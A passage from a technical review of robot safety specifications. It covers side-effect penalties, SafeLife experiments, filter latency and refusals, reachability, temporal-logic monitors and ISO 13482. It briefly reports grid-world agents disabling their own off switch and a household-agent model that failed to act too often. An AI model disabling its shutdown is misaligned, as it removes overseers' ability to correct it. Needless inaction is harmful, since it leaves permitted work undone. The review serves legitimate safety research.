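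Temporal logic also still requires someone to list the hazards. SafeManip reduces the work by attaching rules to properties instead of individual objects. Its catalogue assigns 60 properties, such as "raw" or "fragile", to 262 kinds of objects and kitchen fixtures. A rule about raw food then applies to any new food labelled raw, but a new type of harm still requires a new rule. For example, none of the four household rules in the table covers taps, so a robot could obey them all and still flood the bathroom.

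## Can a penalty on side effects replace a list of harms?

Semantic filters and temporal-logic monitors start from a list of hazards, so they miss any harm that nobody listed. Reinforcement learning designers have the same problem when they write a reward, because they can't list everything the system should leave alone. Some researchers have therefore tried penalising change itself. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change that the task doesn't require is more likely to be bad than good.

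An impact measure is a number for how much the robot has changed the world, used as a penalty. It requires three choices. The baseline s′ is the state with which the designer compares the actual state s. The deviation measure d says how far apart the two are. The weight β sets how much task reward the robot should give up to avoid one unit of deviation. With r as the reward for the task, the robot maximises

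r − β·d(s, s′)

### Pushing the vase off the table or going round it

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure deviation by what the robot can no longer bring about. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the robot can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives a lower value the longer the trip takes.) Relative reachability is the average loss over all N possible states:

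d(s, s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over every state y

Suppose a robot has to clear plates from a table with a vase on it. The vase is whole or broken and the plates are on the table or put away, which makes four states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four. Once it has pushed the vase off the table, it can reach only the two with a broken vase, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it goes round the vase, d = 0, because it can still put the plates back. Let clearing the table earn a reward of 1, let the longer way reduce that reward by 0.1, and subtract the penalty once, at the end.

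| | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the vase off | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Go round it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The robot spares the vase at any weight above 0.2, although nobody told it that vases matter.

A simpler measure would depend only on whether the robot can still return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible action, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a grid world, a simulated floor of squares, where an agent has to push a box out of its way. Neither available push can be undone exactly, but one wedges the box in a corner permanently. The agent pushed the box into the corner under the simpler measure but took the longer, safer path under relative reachability.

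Relative reachability penalizes further damage, but by less each time. In a room with many vases, each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, which could correct this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

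### Preserving the ability to do other things

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the robot several auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the robot could still collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

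penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals

The robot's reward for an action falls by λ times this penalty, divided by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). The division makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. λ has the same role as β.

At the table, let the auxiliary goals be displaying flowers, loading the dishwasher and polishing the table, with these invented values:

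| Attainable reward | Do nothing | Push the vase off | Go round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Dishwasher | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Polishing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Penalty divided by 2.4 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

With λ = 1, pushing the vase off scores 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 and going round it scores 0.9 − 0.04 = 0.86.

The careful route still receives a penalty of 0.04, because a cleared table is easier to polish and the formula counts improvements as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose to count both because a robot that disables its own off switch can better achieve almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. In their grid-world tests, the agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch.

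The auxiliary goals can be unrelated to vases. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour in their grid worlds. Their explanation is that damage tends to obstruct many goals at once, so almost any sample of goals will include some that it affects.

### Which baseline?

Only the robot moves in the vase example, so every baseline gives the same answer. The answers differ once other things are happening in the room.

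The obvious baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state. One of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds contains a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and touching the dish doesn't get it there any sooner. But once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. It did this whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility, and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. A household robot with this baseline would have a reason to take food away from a resident before they ate it.

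The designer could instead compare the current state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had never acted. The robot is then not penalized for the eaten sushi, but it may undo its own good work. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the run. Most versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The exceptions included undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses of reachability. Rescuing the vase makes no state unreachable, so the agent had no penalty to remove by putting it back.

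The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, and after that the intact vase is part of the baseline. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but the comparison also misses delayed effects. A second after a robot turns on the hob, the soup is hardly warmer than it would have been, and by the time it boils over, the boiling soup is part of the baseline.

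Turner and colleagues use the example of an off switch to show how large the error can be. Suppose the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step's reward counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch is then worth 250. Waiting one step is still worth 249, because the agent can disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference between the two, which is only 1, even though the agent is choosing between a value of 250 and being switched off.

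The remedy is to simulate both futures with the robot doing nothing further, and compare them. This needs a model of how soup heats up, which the collision filter lacked. The simulated robot also never finishes what it started. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from later work by Krakovna's group, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind would knock over a vase indoors if the door stayed open. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. By the same reasoning, a robot is penalized for a kitchen accident when it turns on the hob. With attainable utility, it is penalized again for turning the hob off, because that also changes the future compared with doing nothing.

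Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers need a new baseline that lets a robot undo the means to its goal, such as an open door, but not the results, such as a rescued vase. They suggest that a causal graph of the task could separate the two. Their catalogue contains two more failures that a better treatment of undoing would not repair:

- **Doing nothing can be dangerous.** Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver stops steering. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car costs nothing. The definitions of harm that compare an action with a default have the same weakness.
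- **Small actions can have large, meaningless effects.** In a chaotic system such as the weather, any movement eventually changes everything. A high weight then stops the robot from moving, while a low one no longer prevents real damage.

*HomeLoop* (2026) provides some evidence on the first point by testing AI agents that control a robot and connected household devices in simulated homes. The agents intervened wrongly more often than they failed to intervene, which favours caution. But one model failed to act so often that the paper considers restraint alone insufficient.

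### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) reported the first larger tests. SafeLife is a set of computer-generated puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns stand in the way, but they don't affect the score, so the agent has no reason to spare them. Some levels also contain spawners, cells that keep producing yellow life at random.

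To measure side effects, the researchers compared the patterns left at the end of each run with those that would have grown without the agent. During training they used a cruder penalty, which charged the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. They then tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels. These are the average results for removing red patterns, with damage as a share of the maximum possible:

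| Levels | Weight | Task completed | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 76% | 27% | – |
| Static | 1 | 70% | 19% | – |
| Static | 2 | 53% | 10% | – |
| With spawners | 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| With spawners | 1 | 29% | 10% | 87% |
| With spawners | 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |

In the static levels, the penalty moderately reduced both damage and performance. In the levels with spawners, it caused additional damage. New yellow cells counted as deviations from the starting state, so the agent destroyed the yellow patterns, which it had left almost untouched without a penalty. (About 10 percent damage is measurement noise.) At the highest penalty weight, the agent damaged little because it did almost nothing. In a separate task that only required finding the exit, a weight of 0.1 reduced the success rate from 64 to 7 percent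 without reducing the damage.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its view of the grid into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different situations, then trained on the real task with the penalty. The next table compares it with an agent trained without the penalty.

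| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Removing | About equal | About 75% |
| Building, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The result with spawners matters most, because the cruder penalty usually left the agent with no reward there. On two of the static tasks, though, the cruder penalty prevented more damage. The researchers tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more levels. The agent with the less crude penalty also stopped moving when the penalty's weight was large enough. The penalty shapes only the finished behaviour, so the agent can still cause serious damage while it learns.

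### When is a kitchen table back in the same state?

Reachability requires deciding when two states are the same. This is easy on a grid, but a robot that picks up a mug from a real table and puts it back will miss the old position by a millimetre or two. If only an exact match counts, every movement is irreversible and carrying a mug is penalised like breaking one. Wainwright and Eckersley note a similar problem in SafeLife levels with spawners, where the agent hardly ever sees the same state twice.

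If a designer chooses to count positions within 2 centimetres as equal, a table of 1 by 0.6 metres has 1,500 positions for each object. Three objects can then be arranged in 3.4 billion ways, and ten in about 6 × 10³¹. Relative reachability compares every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world, and propose using a set of representative states. Attainable utility doesn't compare pairs of states, but the robot still has to learn how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal in a scene it may never have seen.

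Setting a tolerance also means deciding which changes are too small to matter. Moving a mug two centimetres is harmless in the middle of a table but can make it fall if it is at the edge. SafeLife's side-effect score uses a graded distance, so moving an object a short way adds little to the score, while destroying it adds as much as moving it very far. This works better than a sharp limit, but it still scores a two-centimetre move the same wherever the mug stands.

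Whether a change is reversible depends on who could reverse it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, contrast a broken vase, which nobody can restore, with marks on a wall, which somebody can paint over even if the robot can't. A measure based on the robot's own abilities would count both as permanent. It would also miss reversible changes that hurt people before they are reversed. For example, a robot that leaves a laundry basket on the stairs can pick it up again, so undiscounted relative reachability assigns no penalty for leaving it there unless the simulated future includes somebody falling.

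Cooking, by contrast, consists largely of irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an omelette to argue for a penalty over a strict ban. If the robot always had to be able to restore the starting state, it could never break eggs, however much somebody wanted an omelette. With a penalty, the robot can break eggs when the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but it still has no reason to break the vase for the small gain from a shortcut.

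Whether one weight β can both permit the omelette and protect the vase depends on the rewards and penalties. Suppose the omelette is worth 1, the shortcut past the vase is worth 0.1, and breaking either the eggs or the vase carries a penalty of 0.5β. Any β between 0.2 and 2 then works. If the robot is in a hurry and the shortcut is worth 1.5, protecting the vase requires a β above 3, and at that weight the robot won't make the omelette.

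### Learning side effects from people

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe two accidents with robot vacuum cleaners that show why designers can't foresee every side effect. A vacuum in Florida drove through animal droppings and spread them around the house. Another, in South Korea, sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Both vacuums were doing their task, but their models didn't cover what went wrong.

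Saisubramanian and colleagues propose, as one remedy, letting people report side effects after the robot has caused them. The robot turns these reports into a second objective, with larger penalties for more serious effects. The task keeps priority, but the designer sets a slack, the amount of task performance the robot may give up to reduce side effects. For example, if the fastest way to clear a table takes 100 seconds and the slack is 15, the robot chooses the least harmful plan that takes at most 115 seconds. If every plan that spares a vase takes at least 120 seconds, the robot breaks the vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore say that this method does not suit safety-critical harm.

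Constant supervision is tiring, and people's feedback can be late or biased. The robot's state must also include whatever caused a complaint for the robot to learn from it. If its state doesn't include the rug, it can't learn that pushing a box is fine on tiles but soils the rug. For robots with such a limited state, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest changing the surroundings instead. A resident could roll up the rug before the robot starts.

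A robot that asks before acting avoids the first accident. In a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that Saisubramanian and colleagues review, the robot assumes it may not change any feature it is unsure about. If it can't complete the task that way, it asks a person which features it may change.

There is little evidence from real robot arms. Two searches of arXiv preprints since January 2025, one on side effects that robot arms learn from feedback and one on impact penalties in household tasks, found no test of an impact measure on an arm or in a simulated household. Such narrow searches could easily have missed one, but they did find related work that learns from people or from accidents. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats an operator's interventions as evidence of the operator's preferences and uses them to train a Franka arm on three real tasks. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026),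 an AI agent writes programs for real robots and turns each mishap into a rule for later programs. After one robot's base swung into a cabinet during a turn, the agent checked the floor area that each movement of the base would sweep. After a Franka arm hit a camera with its elbow, the agent avoided unusual postures. These rules are again a list of harms, and the agent adds each one only after an accident.

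### How good is the penalty as a safety specification?

An impact measure's advantage is that it can reduce harms nobody has listed. The robot in the example spared the vase without a rule about vases. In all four SafeLife tasks, the agent with attainable utility preservation damaged the green patterns less than the agent without a penalty, even though its auxiliary goal meant nothing to anyone. The reduction ranged from about a quarter to almost three quarters.

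But a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. With β = 1, the robot breaks the vase whenever the shortcut saves more than 0.5, whereas a collision filter does not weigh collisions against reward. The penalty's weight is also hard to set. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the robot does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights can be so narrow that one step takes the robot from doing nothing to doing damage. In the grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, the agents never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

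The measure also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. The system will prefer a process that releases 1 kilogram of poison to one that releases 100 kilograms of oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that as well.

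In a kitchen, the equivalent of the poison is a chopped nut in the soup of a guest with a nut allergy. If the robot's state doesn't include the ingredients, adding the nut incurs no penalty. If it does, relative reachability penalizes adding the nut because the robot can't take it out again. But adding a pinch of salt is just as irreversible and gets the same penalty, so a weight high enough to keep nuts out of the soup would keep salt out too. The measure could distinguish the two only with a model of the guest's allergy, and a designer who has that model can forbid the nut directly.

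### Turning the penalty into a budget

A designer who wants a limit instead of a penalty can cap the total impact and let the robot maximise its reward below the cap. Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty's weight acts as a Lagrange multiplier, so the best plan under a given penalty is also the best plan under some cap. If the cap applies only to the average over many runs, a single run can still exceed it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight after each outcome to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a target, but this does not limit any single event either.

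A filter could enforce a cap on the total impact of each run. It would store the impact so far, as it stores any other fact about the past, and block any action that would exceed the cap. With the stepwise baseline, doing nothing always adds zero impact, so the robot always has a permitted action. With the starting state as the baseline, a cat could use up the allowed impact by breaking the vase, and the filter couldn't prevent this because it controls only the robot.

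The budget can protect the vase however large the reward for breaking it, but it also fails to distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. A cap of 0.3 rules out breaking the vase, which has a penalty of 0.5, but also rules out making the omelette. A cap of 0.6 allows either one and leaves the choice to the robot. Small penalties also add up. If the budget is 1 per day and moving a mug has a penalty of 0.005, the robot uses up its budget after moving 200 mugs. With attainable utility, turning off the hob also has a penalty, so the filter would then stop the robot from turning it off.

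Lindner and colleagues also propose treating a high penalty as a reason to ask a person. A robot about to make a change with a penalty of 0.5 could ask whether it may break the eggs, and a resident can answer in a second. This helps less with the nut, which gets the same penalty as the salt, so the robot would have to ask about every ingredient or about none.

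## What do richer specifications cost in computing time and refused motions?

A robot that asks a resident about every ingredient has to wait for each answer. Automatic checks also take time, and the time available depends on which control loop uses the result. The innermost loop of an arm such as the Franka adjusts the motors 1,000 times a second. The safety filter usually runs more slowly, and a learned policy more slowly still. A vision-language model can take seconds to process an image and write an answer.

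Wilkinson and colleagues timed their barrier filter for a seven-joint arm. Computing the barrier function for the whole workspace took about 2 milliseconds, and finding the nearest permitted command took about 3. Ravichandran and colleagues timed five vision-language models for CORE, a filter that derives rules from camera images. The models took between 2.2 and 26.6 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. The table converts such times into distance for a robot moving at 0.5 m/s.

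| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle of the motor controller | 1 ms | 0.5 mm |
| Barrier function and optimisation for the arm | 5 ms | 2.5 mm |
| One command from a policy that runs 15 times a second | 67 ms | 3.3 cm |
| One control step in CORE | 100 ms | 5 cm |
| Image check with Gemma 3 27B, the model CORE uses | 4.1 s | 2.05 m |
| Image check with Qwen3-VL 30B | 26.6 s | 13.3 m |

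Slower models were not always more accurate. Gemma 3 27B identified 85 percent of the unsafe areas correctly, compared with 73 percent for Qwen3-VL, which reasons at length before answering. The smaller Gemma 3 12B took 2.2 seconds and got 67 percent right. If every image were an independent chance to spot a hazard, the 12B model would take 3.3 seconds on average to find it and the 27B model 4.8. But successive images are similar, which reduces the smaller model's advantage.

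Making a model faster can also lead a filter to refuse more permitted motions. When the researchers stopped Gemma 3 27B from writing out its reasoning, it took 2.8 seconds instead of 4.1, but the share of safe areas it identified correctly fell from 91 to 61 percent. A small model that answers one narrow question, such as whether a hand is visible, can respond in a fraction of a second.

### What can a filter do about an old verdict?

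If a check takes 1.5 seconds and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.75 metres between taking the image and receiving the result. With a deceleration of 1 m/s², it needs another 0.125 metres to stop. The filter can therefore act in time only on hazards that were at least 0.875 metres away when the camera took the image.

The robot has even less time to react to a hazard that appears between images. The verdict is 1.5 seconds old when it arrives, and if the model only then starts on a new image, the robot relies on the old verdict for another 1.5 seconds. If someone puts down a wet-floor sign just after the first image, the robot may drive for 3 seconds and cover 1.5 metres before the filter has a rule about the sign.

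A late rule also undermines the filter's safety proof. CORE's barrier condition keeps the robot inside the permitted area only if no map update marks the robot's current position as unsafe. If the rule arrives after the robot has entered the forbidden area, the filter can only drive it back out.

The simplest remedy is for the robot to slow down. If the camera can reliably show a hazard from 1 metre away and a verdict can be 3 seconds old, the robot can stop in time only at speeds up to about 0.32 m/s. CORE's probabilistic guarantee includes a similar calculation, based on how many images the model can process while the robot crosses the 4 metres that are clear at the start. At 0.5 m/s the crossing takes 8 seconds, long enough for one complete check with Gemma 3 27B but not quite two. At 0.2 m/s there is time for four checks.

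Another remedy is to widen the safety margin as the verdict gets older. For a person who may walk at 1.6 m/s, the margin has to grow by 4.8 metres in 3 seconds, which is more than the length of many kitchens. A fast detector therefore has to track positions, while the slow model supplies facts that change less often, such as whether a cup is full. If the detector loses track of an object, the filter should return to the cautious rule, because the next object detected there may be a different one.

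Permissions can also expire faster than prohibitions, because an outdated permission can lead to an injury, while an outdated prohibition only causes a detour. The filter can drop the label "safe" from an area after a few seconds but keep the label "unsafe" until a new image shows otherwise. CORE instead gives old and new sightings of a map cell equal weight, so a cell that has appeared safe in ten images stays permitted until more than ten comparable images show it as unsafe. Ravichandran and colleagues leave environments that change over time to future work.

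### Why does adding objects to the state cost so much?

A barrier filter needs little computing time because it solves a small problem for the present moment only. For the Franka arm, the unknowns are seven joint velocities, and each of the 30 points on the arm adds one linear constraint. The barrier function occupies a million-cell grid of physical space, with 100 cells along each axis, and extra joints would not add dimensions. This works because the filter assumes that the arm carries out commanded velocities accurately, so it doesn't have to model braking.

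Reachability analysis does model braking, so it has to cover all 14 of the arm's variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates the size of a grid with 101 points per variable. Two variables need 10,201 points, while six need more than a trillion, which would take several terabytes to store. At the same resolution, the arm would need more than 10²⁸ points.

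Coarser grids shorten the computation but don't always make it practical. Wang and colleagues use a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million, for their five-variable race-track vehicle. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, report that the computation for a six-variable vehicle took more than 115 hours on a coarsened grid, and that the resulting controller still crashed. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) notes that graphics processors shorten the computation but don't reduce the exponential demand for memory.

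Computing time rises further when the designer adds the variables needed to define harm by its consequences. Adding soup temperature with 101 grid points makes the grid 101 times as large. A yes-or-no property such as "the cup is full" splits the system into two modes, each with its own value function. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes an algorithm whose computing time grows with the square of the number of modes, because it checks every possible switch between modes at every step. Each yes-or-no property doubles the number of modes and quadruples the computing time, so ten properties multiply it by about a million. Doubling the time horizon only doubles the computing time.

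These figures mean that an engineer can compute the braking behaviour of a simple vehicle in advance, but not the behaviour of an arm in a kitchen with ten relevant objects. A precomputed result also applies only to the scene in the model, and Derajić notes that repeating the computation for every newly observed environment would take too long while the robot is moving.

### What do faster approximations give up?

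Gould and colleagues avoid the advance computation by tracking a box instead of a single predicted motion. The box has a lower and an upper bound for each variable and contains every state the vehicle could reach under limited disturbances. Updating it takes only about twice as much computation as simulating one ordinary motion. If the whole box stays clear of obstacles, the planned commands are safe for the length of the prediction. In a racing simulation, this method reduced safety violations by more than 99 percent.

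The proof still holds, but only over the prediction horizon. The planner also rejects some harmless motions, because a box may include states that the vehicle can't reach, and an obstacle may lie in that part of the box.

*HJ-Gauss* replaces the grid with random samples. Its memory use grows with the number of samples times the number of variables, so a million samples of a 14-variable state require storing about 14 million numbers. The designer still has to determine whether a million samples are enough, and adding memory alone doesn't settle that.

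Neural networks shift most of the work to training. Derajić's networks evaluate safety in real time, and one of his methods handles systems with up to 13 variables. Several of them keep part of the proof by learning only a correction to the distance:

estimated value = distance to the obstacle − correction, where the correction is never negative

The estimate can therefore never be positive inside a known obstacle, however badly the network has learned. But it can be wrong about whether the robot can stop in time. Suppose a robot is 0.2 metres from a wall and needs 0.25 metres to stop. The true value is −0.05 metres. If the network gives a correction of 0.1 metres instead of 0.25, the estimate is +0.1 metres and the filter treats an unavoidable collision as avoidable. For this reason, Derajić calls the learned functions barrier candidates.

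Such errors are also harder to measure in the systems that need the approximation most. *ConDR* (2026), which trains networks to estimate reachability cautiously, compares its results for a three-variable aircraft problem with a grid solution that is exact to within the grid's resolution. It has no such solution for its tests with nine and 13 variables because the grid would be too large. Test runs can still reveal collisions, but not how close the learned safe set is to the true one.

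Wang and colleagues base their advice mainly on the number of variables and on whether the designer has equations for the motion. They recommend classical methods for small systems with known equations and prefer learning for large ones. If the designer can only run the system and observe the result, they recommend reinforcement learning.

### Are temporal rules cheap to check?

Checking a temporal rule during a run takes little computation, because the monitor only looks up the automaton's next state. Basin and colleagues also cover automata that may be in several states at once, for which the monitor stores the whole set of current states. Checking 20 household rules requires only 20 small automata running in parallel.

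The slowest computations happen before the robot starts, so the robot never has to wait for them. In one of these, the designer checks once whether a monitor can enforce a given rule at all. Basin and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete for rules written as finite automata or in LTL, so it needs only polynomial memory but can take exponential time. The check is quick for a rule with three states but may be impractical for a long rulebook.

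Deadlines make the problem harder. In Basin and colleagues' automaton for "deliver within 3 time units", each tick leads to a new state. A ten-minute stove rule would need about 600 states if the clock ticked every second and 600,000 if it ticked every millisecond, although the written rule would be only a few digits longer. Deciding whether a rule with such time limits can be enforced is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory needed to decide it can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. A designer can often avoid this by using a coarse clock, since a few seconds rarely matter in cooking.

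If a robot must respond to a failure by undoing all its earlier steps in reverse order, the monitor needs a stack that can grow without limit. Basin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every rule of this type, whether a monitor can enforce it, although a particular rule may be easy to decide. If the number of steps to undo is limited, a finite automaton can represent the rule.

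Planning takes more computing time than monitoring because the robot has to choose future motions that satisfy the rules. A common method for STL adds a 0-or-1 variable for each condition at each time step to record whether the condition holds. A ten-minute plan with ten steps a second has 6,000 steps, so a single condition can add 6,000 variables. Modern solvers can discard most combinations of values without trying them, but the solving time is hard to predict, so the method is risky inside a fast control loop.

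A shield needs a strategy that works however the surroundings respond. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that constructing such a strategy from an arbitrary LTL formula can take doubly exponential time. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) is 65,536 at n = 4 and about 4 billion at n = 5. Designers therefore use restricted forms of temporal logic. For one widely used form, GR(1), the time grows only polynomially with the number of states.

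But the number of states can be large. Twenty independent rules with two permitted states each have more than a million combinations. The monitors don't have to track these combinations because each one checks only its own rule. A shield does if the rules compete for the robot's time, for example when the robot has to wash a knife and turn off the stove by different deadlines.

### When do the rules leave no permitted command?

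Richer specifications also make a filter refuse more motions. A filter that must catch every hazard has to refuse some safe motions, because it cannot distinguish some safe situations from hazardous ones. This overlap sets a minimum share of refusals, and safety margins add to it.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a box 30 centimetres wide through a 70-centimetre gap, with 20 centimetres of clearance on each side. On each side, the filter adds a margin of 10 centimetres because it checks only selected points on the arm and its load, 5 for errors in the depth camera, and 5 for a delay of 0.1 seconds at 0.5 m/s. Each margin is reasonable, but together they use up all the clearance.

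The designer can reopen the gap by spacing the points more closely, which takes more computation. When Wilkinson and colleagues reduced the spacing from 10 to 5 centimetres, the arm needed 121 points instead of 30. This would save 5 centimetres on each side of the gap but require about four times as many constraints. With a spacing of 20 centimetres or more, the optimisation sometimes had no solution in their workspace.

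Rules can also conflict even when each one is easy to satisfy alone. Suppose a person 0.8 metres away walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. Under the barrier condition used earlier, the arm must back away at 0.6 m/s or more. But the arm is holding a full cup, an open laptop is 0.3 metres behind the cup, and the cup may approach the laptop at no more than 0.4 m/s. Unless the arm can move sideways, no command satisfies both rules.

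A filter that relaxes its constraints then has to divide the violation between the two rules. Let s₁ be the violation of the rule about the person and s₂ the violation of the rule about the laptop, both in metres per second. They must add up to at least 0.2. If the filter minimises

10,000·s₁² + 100·s₂²

then s₁ is about 0.002 and s₂ about 0.198. The arm backs away from the person at almost the required speed and puts the laptop at risk. This is a sensible result, but it comes from the weights, so the designer has to rank the harms in advance.

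Wilkinson and colleagues combine all obstacles into one smooth barrier function, which avoids many conflicts between separately designed constraints. A semantic filter could add the space above the laptop to the same function. But that wouldn't resolve a conflict between avoiding an obstacle and keeping the cup upright, because the upright rule concerns the cup's angle, not its position.

CORE's optimisation always has a solution, because its robot can stand still and its model contains no moving hazards. If a person were walking towards the robot, standing still would no longer be a guaranteed solution.

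### How much task success do filters cost?

Every extra rule can block harmless tasks by mistake. If 50 rules each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless tasks, independently of one another, together they block 39 percent.

The loss was smaller in CORE's tests on a physical robot. The robot completed 13 of 15 harmless routes with CORE and all 15 with an obstacle-avoidance filter. With only 15 harmless runs, the true share that CORE blocks could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent.

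The effect of other filters on task success depends on why the policy fails without them. Beaudin and colleagues' filter lowered the success rate of a real arm by pushing it away from its usual path. Nakamura and colleagues' filter raised the success rate in the block-lifting task, since toppling a neighbouring block had often ruined the run. A filter therefore reduces task success little when the hazard and the task failure are the same event, and more when the policy could have finished the task by doing something dangerous.

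Frequent stops can themselves be dangerous, as the stranded taxis in San Francisco showed. They also give users a reason to switch the filter off. If the risk is constant, a filter that prevents 99 percent of accidents while on, but is off a fifth of the time, prevents about 79 percent overall. A less strict filter that prevents 90 percent and stays on would do better. The experiments on robot arms used short, supervised runs, so they can't show how long a household would tolerate the interruptions.

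### How do the methods compare?

The table assumes that each method works as its designers intend. "Offline" means before the robot starts its task.

| Method | What it can express | Cost at run time | Cost offline | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision filter with a barrier function | Distances, speeds and forbidden regions | Milliseconds per command | Finding a valid barrier function | Proof, if the model and measurements are right |
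| Reachability on a grid | Any failure set over about five or six variables | A table lookup | Up to days; memory grows exponentially | Largest safe set, apart from grid errors |
| Reachability with boxes | Regions to avoid under limited disturbances | About two simulations per candidate plan | A model of the motion | Proof for the prediction horizon |
| Learned or latent filter | Failures that people can label in recordings | One or more network evaluations | Recordings and training | Usually statistical, and only for some components |
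| Semantic filter with a vision-language model | Regions defined by the meaning of objects | Seconds for new rules, milliseconds to enforce them | General guidance and calibration | Proof for the regions, at most a probability for the rules |
| Temporal-logic monitor | Order and timing of events | A lookup per rule | Exponential in the worst case | Exact for events it can block, if the propositions are true |
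| Temporal-logic shield | The same, including avoidance of dead ends | A lookup | Doubly exponential in the worst case | Proof for the modelled surroundings |
| Impact penalty | Changes that nobody has listed | Little after training | Training, including any auxiliary goals | None for a single run |

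## Which hazards beyond contact do the robot safety standards cover?

A manufacturer choosing among these methods first needs to know which hazards its robot must handle, and safety standards identify some of them. The main standard for household robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers robots that carry people, robots that physically assist them, and "mobile servant robots", which travel around and handle objects. *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body BSI, lists tasks for these robots such as carrying drinks, picking objects up from the floor and switching equipment on or off. Compliance is voluntary, but BSI notes that a court could use the standard as a benchmark after a serious incident.

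The standard combines a list of hazards with a procedure. The manufacturer identifies every potential source of harm, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduces the risk through design, protective measures, and warnings and instructions. For a robot that carries soup, these could be a container with a lid, a limit on tilting, and a note in the manual. The manufacturer must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to ISO, what counts as acceptable depends on the application and the intended use.

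### The fifteen hazard groups

ISO 13482:2014 sorts its safety requirements into 15 groups of hazards. The table arranges these groups by how they relate to physical contact. It subdivides motion and emissions as in a draft of the revised standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024). The last column draws on the standards that ISO 13482 refers to and on a separate collection of test methods, ISO's *Robotics* (2020).

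| Hazard groups | Clauses | Link to contact | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot motion, including collisions and loss of stability | 5.10 | Direct | Stability and stopping distance |
| Robot shape; moving components | 5.6, 5.13 | Direct | Gaps that could crush a body part; safety distances |
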